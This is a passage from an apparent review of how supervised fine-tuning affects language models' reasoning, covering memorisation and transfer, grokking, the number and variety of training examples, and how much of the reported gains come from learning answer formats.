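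It did improve when no more than half the answers were wrong. When half are wrong, each identity in the five-person training set is still right 70 percent of the time, so the data favours the correct rule. This makes the result less surprising than the one for Llama3-8B, but it shows that training on answers alone can work even when many of them are wrong.

Experiments with small models suggest how a model can memorise wrong answers without losing a correct method. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct sums even for the mislabelled training problems. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and its accuracy on new problems stayed nearly perfect.

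The researchers then decoded the first digit of the answer from the model's internal state after each layer. For mislabelled problems, the second layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10 percent of the time. By the next layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The model was apparently still doing the addition and then overriding the result, so a model with a high memorisation score can still have a general method. However, Du and colleagues used only small shares of wrong answers, and they expect generalisation to collapse if the share gets high enough.

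### Evidence from inside the models

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They gave fine-tuned models 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements about who was a knight or knave, and fitted a probe to each layer's output to tell the correct statements from the incorrect ones. Accuracy was nearly perfect around the 14th or 15th layer, while in the original model it was usually below 90 percent.

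However, this is the probe's accuracy on the same 400 statements that the researchers used to fit it. Each layer of Llama3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can usually separate 400 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. The lower accuracy in the original model suggests that fine-tuning changed something, but the near-perfect figure can't show that the models represent the truth of new statements. To show that, the researchers would need to test the probe on puzzles they hadn't used to fit it.

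*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of this kind for a different task. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about fictional people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" To answer, the model has to identify Jennifer's instructor and then that person's teacher, without writing down the intermediate step. The researchers fitted probes on 80 percent of their examples and tested them on the rest. They found that the model's state just before the answer contained information about every intermediate person.

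They also checked whether the model used this information by taking the internal state from a question with a different intermediate person and inserting it while the model processed the original question. Changing the first person mattered most in the first layer, and changing later ones mattered in deeper layers. The model was evidently looking up one person after another. Lin and colleagues also intervened in the arithmetic model they had trained on ordered steps. When they blocked its access to earlier steps, it could no longer solve the problems. A similar intervention on Knights and Knaves would be more convincing than the probe.

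### Is transfer between puzzle sizes general reasoning?

A seven-person puzzle is harder than a three-person puzzle but uses the same definitions and types of statement. Solving it after training only on three-person puzzles is good evidence that a model has learned a reusable procedure, but not that it has improved at logic in general. The study didn't test whether the models got better at other kinds of deduction.

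Other results suggest that such an improvement would be unusual. In *MatheMagic*, the fine-tuned model succeeded on a held-out type of maths task only if the task's rule was exceptionally simple. Even on Knights and Knaves, gains can be small. *Logic-RL* (2025) applied the memorisation score to a model fine-tuned on its own shortest correct responses, and found that memorisation rose quickly but accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. That model was trained on its own responses instead of bare answers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

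### Why SimpleLogic looked so different

BERT failed to learn a reliable procedure from 560,000 SimpleLogic problems, while GPT-4o-mini made large gains with 10,000 puzzles. Several differences could explain this.

Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini are much more capable than BERT-base. Pretraining had probably taught them what "if and only if" means and exposed them to similar puzzles, so they didn't have to learn everything from the answers.

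Each answer also contains more information, up to eight bits for a puzzle with eight people instead of one bit for a true-or-false question. But the 10,000 puzzles together supply at most 80,000 bits, compared with 560,000 for the SimpleLogic training set, so the total information can't be the reason.

The form of the answer may matter more. GPT-4o-mini writes the identities one after another and can use the earlier ones to work out the later ones. Once it has written that Oliver is a knight, it can identify Jacob from Oliver's statement alone. The list therefore works a little like a reasoning trace, although the model has to identify the first person before writing anything else. BERT had to produce a single label in one step. Asking about only one person per puzzle would show how much the list helps.

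The biggest difference may be in the tests. BERT failed on SimpleLogic when the problems came from a different generator. Xie and colleagues changed the puzzle size, the wording and individual statements, but every puzzle came from the same basic generator, so they never gave the Knights and Knaves models the kind of test that exposed BERT's shortcuts. A comparable test could change how often the characters use "and" and "or", or include only puzzles that can't be solved by direct deductions.

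### Facts in the question and facts in memory

A Knights and Knaves question contains all the information needed to answer it. Pretrained models do much worse when they have to combine facts they learned separately during fine-tuning.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this on four models, including GPT-4o-mini and the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included every individual fact. For 450 of the pairs, it also included questions that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without reasoning steps.

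On the other 243 pairs, the models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Training them to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help.

The models could combine two new facts without written reasoning if both appeared in the same training document or in the question. They could also often combine one invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining. This fits the Knights and Knaves result, since each puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it. A failure to combine separately learned facts is therefore weak evidence against other kinds of reasoning.

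Yao and colleagues trained small models that learned to combine separate facts, but each extra step required far more data. In their larger dataset, 20,000 questions were enough for the models to learn two-step questions almost perfectly. Three-step questions required 200,000, and four-step questions required two million. With one million, accuracy on four-step questions was still only 6.3 percent.

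The number of possible combinations seems to be the main reason so much data is needed. When the researchers allowed only one relation, such as "teacher", at each of the first two steps, the original 20,000 questions were enough for the model to learn four-step questions. Teaching easier questions first also cut the data needed for four-step questions from 100 times the original amount to five times. Pretrained GPT-2 models also needed much more data.

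### Does more training eventually produce understanding?

Sometimes a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, which researchers call grokking. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), training accuracy is typically perfect while test accuracy stays poor for a long time, then suddenly jumps. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. If grokking were common in fine-tuning, poor transfer could just mean that a researcher had stopped training too soon.

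Xie and colleagues see a connection with their results, but in their experiments accuracy on new puzzles rose along with memorisation instead of jumping long afterwards.

In *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025), long training on questions based on Wikipedia produced a late jump in accuracy and led to a general rule for comparing two facts, but not for chaining them. The researchers added many synthetic questions that combined facts, then trained an 8-layer model from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. On questions about whether two places were in the same country, accuracy for facts that the model had never had to combine in training reached 96 percent, up from 59 percent without the added questions. On questions that required following a chain of facts, accuracy for such facts reached only 7 percent, although the model scored 93 percent on new combinations of facts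 that had appeared in other training chains.

A late jump in test scores doesn't always mean the model has learned the intended procedure. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that reuse the same layers, which makes it easier to look up two facts in a row. One model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps but needed more than a million to combine facts it had seen only in isolation. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both positions of a chain, a model learned the same internal procedure within 300,000 steps. When the added questions used the facts only in the second position, test scores still jumped late, but the model did not go through the intermediate fact.

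Even the models with the right procedure had trouble with new facts. After learning 2,000 more, they could use a new fact as the first step of a chain but not as the second. They needed another long period of training, or many more examples, before they could use new facts in both steps. He and colleagues conclude that grokking had gradually connected memorised facts to an existing procedure rather than producing full mastery of the rule.

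There is less evidence about pretrained models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found delayed generalisation for five grammatical patterns during pretraining. However, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that the original definition of grokking doesn't fully fit pretraining, partly because the data is so varied. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports grokking in language models trained by reinforcement learning, and says most earlier work used supervised training on toy datasets.

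Memorisation can be a useful first stage for a pretrained model. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised links between people using a meaningless symbol. They then learned the symbol's meaning from a few ordinary questions, such as who someone's mother is, and applied it to the other memorised links. This did not require prolonged training. However, retrieving a memorised fact to answer a new question is simpler than multi-step reasoning.

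Continuing to train on the same questions can harm a model. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models that had heavily memorised their training data were less robust on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the prompt ended with a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Llama3-8B also got worse at two-person puzzles when it trained for too long on 10,000 eight-person ones. Developers who hope for a late jump in performance should therefore keep testing the model on changed questions, because the training score doesn't show whether it is improving or getting worse.

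## How the number and variety of examples matter

Researchers usually describe a training set by its number of examples. That number can hide four quantities: how many distinct questions the set contains, how many templates they come from, how many passes the model makes over them, and how many training steps it takes in total. The last depends on the batch size, the number of examples per step:

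$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{passes}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Two invented experiments show how much can differ when both use 1,000 examples and a batch size of 8.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct questions | 1,000 | 250, each with four different worked solutions |
| Templates | 200 | 5 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 16 |
| Training steps | 125 | 2,000 |

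If the model in experiment B did worse on new templates, any of the quantities in the four rows could be the reason. Some researchers now vary these quantities separately. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), for example, treats the number of questions and the number of responses per question as two ways of enlarging a dataset. Researchers can also match the size of two datasets in more than one way, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) uses three when comparing training methods.

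### Many examples from few templates

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) generated many examples from a few dozen templates. They started with a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI and chose two kinds of inference that it handled badly. One involved verbs such as "lend". For example, "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" implies that they will lend some of their land to Italy. It does not imply that they will lend Italy itself, and the dataset labels that claim a contradiction. The other kind involved numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2 years, and did not last less than 5.

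Crowd workers wrote six fillings for each slot, and a program generated every combination. The 28 verb templates produced 91,000 examples, and the 30 number templates produced 602,000. The researchers repeated the experiment with five template-wise splits and plotted average accuracy against the number of training examples.

At first, BERT labeled almost every verb example a valid inference, so it got only 2 percent of the contradictions right. After training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90 percent right. It needed about 10,000 examples for the number questions, and its accuracy on them was nearly perfect at 100,000. Its score on MNLI, its original task, fell by about 2 points after the verb training and by up to 6.5 after the number training.

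A few dozen templates therefore seemed to be enough to teach rules that worked on new templates. But when Rozen and colleagues trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49, it scored less than 70 percent on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They suspect it had memorised which number in each pair was larger. There are only 400 ordered pairs of numbers from 30 to 49, so 20,000 examples would include each pair about 50 times.

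The near-perfect score came from a dataset with numbers from 2 to 999. If the program drew them evenly, there were far too many pairs to memorise, so a wider range of training numbers may have helped the model learn a better rule. Variety mattered more for some features than for others. The model did well on verbs it hadn't trained on, but training on short, simple sentences left it weaker on long, complex ones.

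### Why templates count for more than fillings

Suppose each template in a set of word problems calls for either addition or subtraction. Suppose also that 200 features of the wording, such as the presence of the word "left", each have an even chance of appearing in any template, whatever the operation. With $k$ templates, the expected number of features that separate the two operations perfectly by luck is

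$$200 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

With 5 templates, that is 12.5 misleading features, compared with 0.4 for 10 templates and 0.0004 for 20. Writing 10,000 questions from each template instead of 100 doesn't change these figures. Real templates leave more misleading features than this, because one writer's habits can link the same phrase to the same operation in all of them.

A feature that is the same in every training prompt causes a different problem, because the model can lower its loss without using it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,981 positions from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Every training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". On test prompts that gave the moves other names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down, the success rate rose briefly early in training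 and then fell to almost zero.

The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but scored their replies by the old names. The models succeeded about as often as on the ordinary test. They had learned which moves to make but kept using the old names for them, despite the new names in the prompt.

In a second version of the training data, each prompt used four random words for the moves and explained what they meant. Models trained on this version did far better with unfamiliar names and about as well as before with the usual ones. The same change might work for the Knights and Knaves models, which failed when the roles were swapped. Larger Sokoban boards remained a separate problem, for which Lin and colleagues used reasoning traces.

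*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) kept the underlying questions fixed and varied the number of templates used to present them, from one to about six per dataset. On unfamiliar tasks, two small models generally scored higher with more templates, and their answers depended less on the wording. Each extra template helped less than the one before, and one model did better with two than with three.

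Training on the full set of templates worked better than training on any single one, and the best single template was the same for both models on only about 30 percent of datasets. However, each added template also put another copy of every question into the training data, so some of the benefit could come from extra training. *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing every dataset at 10,000 examples. Performance still generally rose with variety, most clearly with fine-grained variety in the responses.

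### Repeating examples or adding new ones

With a fixed number of training steps, a model can be trained once on many examples or repeatedly on a few. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by fine-tuning three base models on long reasoning traces. Every run in the table below took 51,200 steps with one example per step. The scores are averages over two AIME competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

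| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 passes over 400 examples as after one pass over 51,200. The researchers chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by testing it on the single-pass version, so the comparison should, if anything, have favoured that version. They used one training seed, so small differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of about 20 points in all three models.

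Scores stopped rising around when the models could predict nearly every token of their training responses. After that, Olmo3-7B's scores stayed level and the two Qwen models' scores fell. Olmo3-7B's loss on unseen traces from the same source kept rising during training. This is normally a sign to stop, but a developer who relied on it would have stopped too early.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish responses within the length limit. In a separate analysis of GPQA, Olmo3-7B completed 31 percent of its responses after one pass over 51,200 examples and reached the length limit on the rest. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it completed 99 percent. Among completed responses, accuracy was 43 percent for the first model and 41 percent for the second. The first model may have completed mainly the easier questions, so the second could still have been somewhat better at reasoning.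 But the overall scores make the difference in reasoning look much larger than it was.

More distinct examples still helped when the model also made enough passes over them. With 16 passes over maths traces written by Qwen3-8B, the average score was 26.1 percent for 400 examples and 35.5 percent for 1,600, though the larger run also took four times as many training steps. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in examples raised the average only from 20.6 to 20.8 percent.

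Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already has, though they regard the full explanation as an open problem. Consistent with their suggestion, training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on traces that ended in a right one.

### When a little data makes a model worse

Small sets of traces don't always help. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 maths problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They measured average accuracy on three sets of maths problems, AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH500.

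Fine-tuning on 8,000 traces lowered accuracy even for Qwen2.5-14B, from 50 to 45 percent. That model scored well above its starting point with 16,000 traces and reached 66 percent with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to slightly exceed its starting accuracy. The smallest models never regained their original accuracy. Gemma3-1B fell from 24 percent to about 6 and recovered only to 15 with all 220,000 traces, while Qwen2.5-0.5B ended at 11 percent, down from 14.

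Luo and colleagues think the models learned the style of the traces before the substance. After training on 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reconsidered earlier steps in about 75 percent of their responses, up from under 5 percent. Those responses were much longer, which left more room for mistakes. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly added a list of numbers to get 11,440 before training. After training, it wrongly added 50 to 11,250 to get 11,290, repeated the mistake each of the several times it checked its work, and settled on 11,430.

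The researchers also tested the models on simple arithmetic, where misreading the problem or choosing a bad strategy is unlikely. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30 percent after training on 8,000 traces, and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

More training steps can't explain the recovery. As the dataset grew, the researchers raised the batch size from 8 to 128 and reduced the passes over the data from four to two, so every run took about 3,000 to 4,000 steps. But the smallest datasets therefore had the smallest batches, with the same learning rate. Small batches give noisier weight updates, which may have caused some of the damage. A run with 8,000 traces and a batch size of 128 would help to separate the effect of batch size from that of dataset size.

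Different starting points may explain why these results seem to conflict with the benefits of repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues used base models, which still had to learn to produce a complete answer. Luo and colleagues used models that already gave short, often correct answers, so a change of style could do more harm.

### Are a thousand examples enough?

Two datasets from 2025, LIMO and s1, each contain about 1,000 carefully chosen problems with reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on either one greatly improved its results in maths competitions, which led to claims that a small, well-chosen set is enough. Yu and colleagues cite similar findings in their survey, including an experiment in which ten examples with deliberately corrupted content substantially improved reasoning.

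In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on different numbers of DeepSeek-R1 traces, always making five passes over the data with a batch size of 32. They sorted the 30 AIME'24 problems by difficulty.

| Training traces | Steps (approximate) | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
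| 100 | 16 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 78 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 156 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,563 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% |
| 20,000 | 3,125 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% |

A thousand traces were enough for the medium problems but not for the hard ones. This is partly a result of how the researchers defined medium problems, as those that models trained on small sets got right more than half the time. But larger sets did raise accuracy on hard problems, from 28 to about 50 percent. Another group's model, trained from the same starting point on about a million traces, reached 65 percent. No amount of data in the experiment made a real difference on the four hardest problems. DeepSeek-R1 itself solved those only 9 percent of the time, so models could learn little about them from its traces.

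Careful selection mattered less than claimed. When Sun and colleagues retested the published models, LIMO averaged 53.8 percent on AIME'24 and s1.1, a version of s1 trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, averaged 56.3. A model they trained on 1,000 traces selected only for length and a spread of topics averaged 55.7. Choosing problems similar to the test problems raised the score only slightly, to 56.0, but choosing dissimilar ones lowered it to 49.6.

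The topic of the training examples made surprisingly little difference. Models trained on traces from a single area of maths, such as algebra or logic puzzles, averaged between 51 and 59 percent on the whole competition. A thousand geometry solutions can't teach much number theory, so most of the gain probably came from training the model to write longer, more careful solutions using knowledge it already had. The hard problems were often hard because the model had to get several steps right in a row, which may be why training on more examples continued to help.

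These models also received more training than "a thousand examples" suggests, because a long trace can contain thousands of tokens and LIMO's developers made 15 passes over their data. In the table above, the run with 100 traces had only 16 training steps, so its poor result could reflect too little training as well as too few problems. Kopiczko and colleagues got 24.5 percent from 200 maths traces repeated 32 times and 10.6 percent from 6,400 traces seen once, which suggests that more passes might have improved that run's result.

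Other tasks need far more examples. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a model that fixes software problems over many rounds of interaction improved from solving 6.2 percent of its test tasks to solving 57.8 percent as the training set grew to 60,000 examples, with little gain after 48,000. But more data does not always help. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that doubling a large set of mixed quality barely changed average accuracy and lowered maths accuracy by 4.92 percent. Adding just 0.4 percent more high-quality examples improved the average.

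The two claims are therefore compatible. A small set can be enough when a capable model already has the necessary knowledge and needs to learn when and how to use it. Teaching a new rule takes examples that cover the cases where the rule applies, as with the number ranges in Rozen and colleagues' experiment or the 10,000 eight-person puzzles that GPT-4o-mini trained on.

### What to expect from a small templated set

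Training a model on 1,000 questions from 10 templates, with only final answers as responses, will probably raise its score on new questions from the same templates, whatever it learns. If the model could already do the task, the training may also help it answer questions from new templates more reliably. If it couldn't, it has only ten patterns from which to learn the rule, and it can easily learn a shortcut that fits them instead.

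The best use of extra effort is usually to write more templates and to vary everything in them that the rule doesn't depend on, such as names, number ranges, the order of facts and sentence length. Definitions that could change when the model is used, such as the names of the moves in Sokoban, should also vary in training. Filling the same ten templates another 9,000 times would mostly add practice on those ten patterns.

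A developer can test what is limiting a model with four training runs, one for each combination of 10 or 40 templates and 1,000 or 4,000 questions, using the same number of steps and the same held-out test templates. If four times as many templates improve the results but four times as many questions don't, the training data lacked variety. If neither helps, the answers alone may not contain enough information about the method. Each run needs to be repeated with several seeds, since the differences may be small.

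## How much of the gain is learning the answer format

A program marks the responses on most benchmarks, and it has to find an answer before it can mark it. The instructions might ask for the answer inside a box, or as a single letter on the last line. A model that works out the right number but leaves it in the middle of a sentence usually gets no credit. Let $R$ be the share of responses with an answer the program can read, and $C$ the share of those answers that are correct. Then

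$$\text{accuracy} = R \times C$$

Suppose an untuned model gives a readable answer to 60 percent of questions and gets 40 percent of those right. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent. If fine-tuning makes every answer readable and the model still gets 40 percent of readable answers right, its accuracy rises 16 points to 40 percent, even though it reasons no better than before.

Often both numbers change. If $C$ also rose to 50 percent, the total gain would be 26 points. If we count the change in format first, it accounts for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 points, and better answers account for the other 10. If we count better answers first, they account for 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 points, and format accounts for the other 20. Format's share is therefore 16 to 20 points. The calculation also assumes that readable and unreadable responses come from equally hard questions, which is doubtful when many responses reach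 the length limit, as with Olmo3-7B.

Strict rules for extracting answers can lower a model's score substantially. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that scored 58.5 percent on GSM8K when the program accepted only a number inside the required tags, and 67.7 percent when it accepted a number anywhere in the response. The model looked worse than several similar ones under the strict rule, but level with them under the looser one. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that most extraction failures on the competition problems in MATH came from responses with no boxed answer, not from errors in the program.

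Recent models also lose points for formatting. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tests linguistic reasoning and marks answers with a program that compares them with the key by position, so one missing line can cause a whole set to be marked wrong. Repairing the layout of the responses before marking raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0.

### Ten training examples

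Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, argue that format explains most of what SFT adds to small models' maths scores. By "format" they mean a step-by-step layout, which is much broader than putting the answer in a box. They also asked whether stronger teachers or more data change the result, and whether it holds across models.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths. For each of five maths tests, the researchers trained the model for 20 passes on 10 similar problems, with worked solutions written by its instruction-tuned version. They then repeated the training with damaged examples.

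| Training examples | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0% | +26.3 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% | +24.8 |
| Solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4% | +14.6 |
| Solutions with garbled text | 51.6% | +13.9 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% | +9.0 |
| Final answers only | 8.3% | −29.5 |

The choice of examples hardly mattered. Across five random sets of ten examples, the standard deviation of scores on four of the tests ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 points.

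Ten examples can't teach a model college mathematics, so Yang and colleagues are surely right that the model already had most of the knowledge. Their further claim, that format matters more than content, fits the table less well. The mismatched solutions kept the step-by-step layout but produced only about a third of the full gain. They did worse than the shuffled and garbled solutions, which damaged the layout, and on MATH500 they left the model below its starting score. The model apparently needed examples whose parts belonged together. Wrong final answers did little harm, perhaps because most of the steps before them were sound.

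The last row shows why "format" doesn't fully describe the effect. Training on bare answers taught the model to answer without writing out its steps, and its score fell sharply. Writing out steps helps a model solve problems, so a model that starts doing this may solve more of them, even if it could already do each step.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many answers were readable, so readers can't split the 26 points into $R$ and $C$. The paper also gives two different scores for the untuned model on College Math, 21.6 percent in one comparison and 37.5 percent in another. One may be a misprint. If the higher score is correct, the gain on that test falls from 26 points to 10.

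### More data, other teachers and other models

Adding more data soon stopped helping. With 2 examples from each subset of the training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 62.4 percent on four tests. It reached 65.3 percent with 10 examples per subset, then stayed between 63.3 and 64.2 percent as the number rose to 2,500. Yang and colleagues conclude that more examples of the same kind don't produce deeper reasoning.

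A simpler explanation for the plateau is that the student had little left to learn from its teacher. The teacher that wrote the solutions averaged only 66.8 percent on the same tests, and after 10 examples the student was already within 1.5 points of that. When Sun and colleagues used a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on hard competition problems kept rising up to about 10,000 traces.

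With only ten examples, though, a stronger teacher was often worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 31.2 percent on six tests after training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, below the untuned model's 34.5, but 57.3 after training on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own instruction-tuned version. Yang and colleagues think that the match between the teacher's style and the student's matters more than the teacher's strength. That makes sense if the examples mainly affect which of its existing ways of answering the model uses, since it can't easily switch to one it doesn't have.

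The gain varied greatly across the ten base models tested. The two smaller Qwen maths models each gained about 23 points. Qwen2.5-14B gained 10, Qwen2.5-32B gained 4, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B gained nothing. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6 to 11.2 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B from 15.0 to 16.7.

Yang and colleagues say the gains are small because weak models can't use the format and strong ones already have it. But some of these models may have had too little training. DeepSeek-Math-7B had the same score before and after training on four of the six tests, which suggests its responses barely changed. Llama-3.1-70B's instruction-tuned version scored 41.1 percent, so the base model probably had plenty of ability that ten examples didn't bring out. The researchers also used low-rank adapters for the larger models and full fine-tuning for the smaller ones, which makes comparisons by size unreliable.

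### Questions about time

In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between two benchmarks, TRAM and Test of Time. Both include temporal arithmetic, such as calculating durations, and temporal semantics, such as working out which event came first. The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning traces, without success, and then switched to reinforcement learning. Their results therefore come from training on rewards rather than demonstrations.

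Six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, were trained separately on each half of two benchmarks, Test of Time and TRAM. Average accuracy on new questions from the same half rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points. On the same kind of question from the other benchmark, the change ranged from −3.2 to +1.1 points. A model that had become better at date arithmetic in general should have improved on both. In one exploratory run, the larger Qwen3-32B gained 3.7 points on Test of Time's arithmetic questions after training on TRAM's, but its results showed no consistent pattern.

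The largest transfer was within TRAM, where training on arithmetic raised the semantics score by 11.1 points. Abbood and colleagues read the responses and found that the gain came largely from formatting. Both halves of TRAM use the same prompt template and ask for a multiple-choice letter, so a model that learned to give the letter properly in one half also gave readable answers in the other. The two halves of Test of Time require different answer formats and showed no such transfer.

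Training on TRAM's semantics questions raised the semantics score by 15.2 points, and training on arithmetic questions alone achieved much of that gain. But semantics training added only 3.4 points to the arithmetic score, compared with 23.1 from arithmetic training. Either fewer of the arithmetic answers were unreadable to begin with, or most of the gain from arithmetic training came from something other than learning the format.

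Another experiment shows that the models learned more than the format. The researchers reversed the reward so that wrong answers in the correct format earned the most. Accuracy fell by 26 points on Test of Time's arithmetic questions and 22.8 points on its semantics questions, with smaller drops elsewhere. Unreadable answers can't easily explain the drops, because the models earned no reward unless they followed the format. Abbood and colleagues think that doing well on the benchmarks depends largely on knowing how time usually works. Training on 428 difficult reasoning questions unrelated to time left accuracy on temporal questions unchanged.

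### One digit in Arabic

Some tests rule out unreadable answers. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) compared the probabilities a model gave to the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 immediately after "ANSWER:" and counted the most probable digit as its choice. $R$ was therefore 100 percent before and after training.

They fine-tuned seven models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. Each training response was a single digit. They then tested the models in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are related to Arabic, and in Japanese, Korean and French, which aren't. They also let five of the untuned models write out their reasoning before choosing a digit.

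| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Untuned, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Each language had only 100 test questions, so changes of a few points mean little, but the two GPT-OSS models' gains are far too large to be luck. These gains weren't limited to languages related to Arabic. GPT-OSS-120B gained 44 points in Hebrew, which is related, but also 33 in French and 32 in Korean, which aren't. Across all seven models, the related languages gained about 8 points less than the others after adjusting for starting scores.

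Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training taught the task format. The untuned models could understand most of the passages, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.3 percent when it reasoned first, but it couldn't put the right digit straight after "ANSWER:". The instructions were in Arabic in every test, and the researchers acknowledge that learning to follow them may also have helped.

Fine-tuning and reasoning produced similar gains, but they may have fixed different problems. Reasoning gives a model more computation for each question, while fine-tuning may have improved its ability to find an answer in one step. An improvement in reading that didn't depend on the language would also appear in French and Korean. A better test would be to train the models to choose among four numbered options on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. If their reading scores rose by as much, learning the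 answer format would probably explain the gain.

### Separating elicitation from learning

All these studies suggest that fine-tuning can work as elicitation, bringing out an ability the model already has. That ability can be hidden when the model's answer is unreadable, when it answers before working the problem out, or when it gives the wrong kind of answer for the question. SFT isn't always elicitation, though. Li and Liu point out that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

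The learning curve gives a first indication of how much of the gain comes from learning the format. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that format and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continues to improve with more data. Donoway and colleagues expect the useful information gained per example to fall steadily when training elicits an ability the model already has, but to rise for a while when the model is learning something new. In experiments they describe, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. Learning a format can distort these curves, so they recommend measuring only the answer tokens.

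A more direct control is to show the untuned model a few solved examples in its prompt. If it then scores as well as the fine-tuned model, the training probably added little ability. When Yang and colleagues tried this with two examples, the untuned model's score rose from 16.6 to 29.8 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but fell from 57.7 to 28.1 percent on GSM8K. A prompt that doesn't raise the score is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught something new, because another prompt might have worked.

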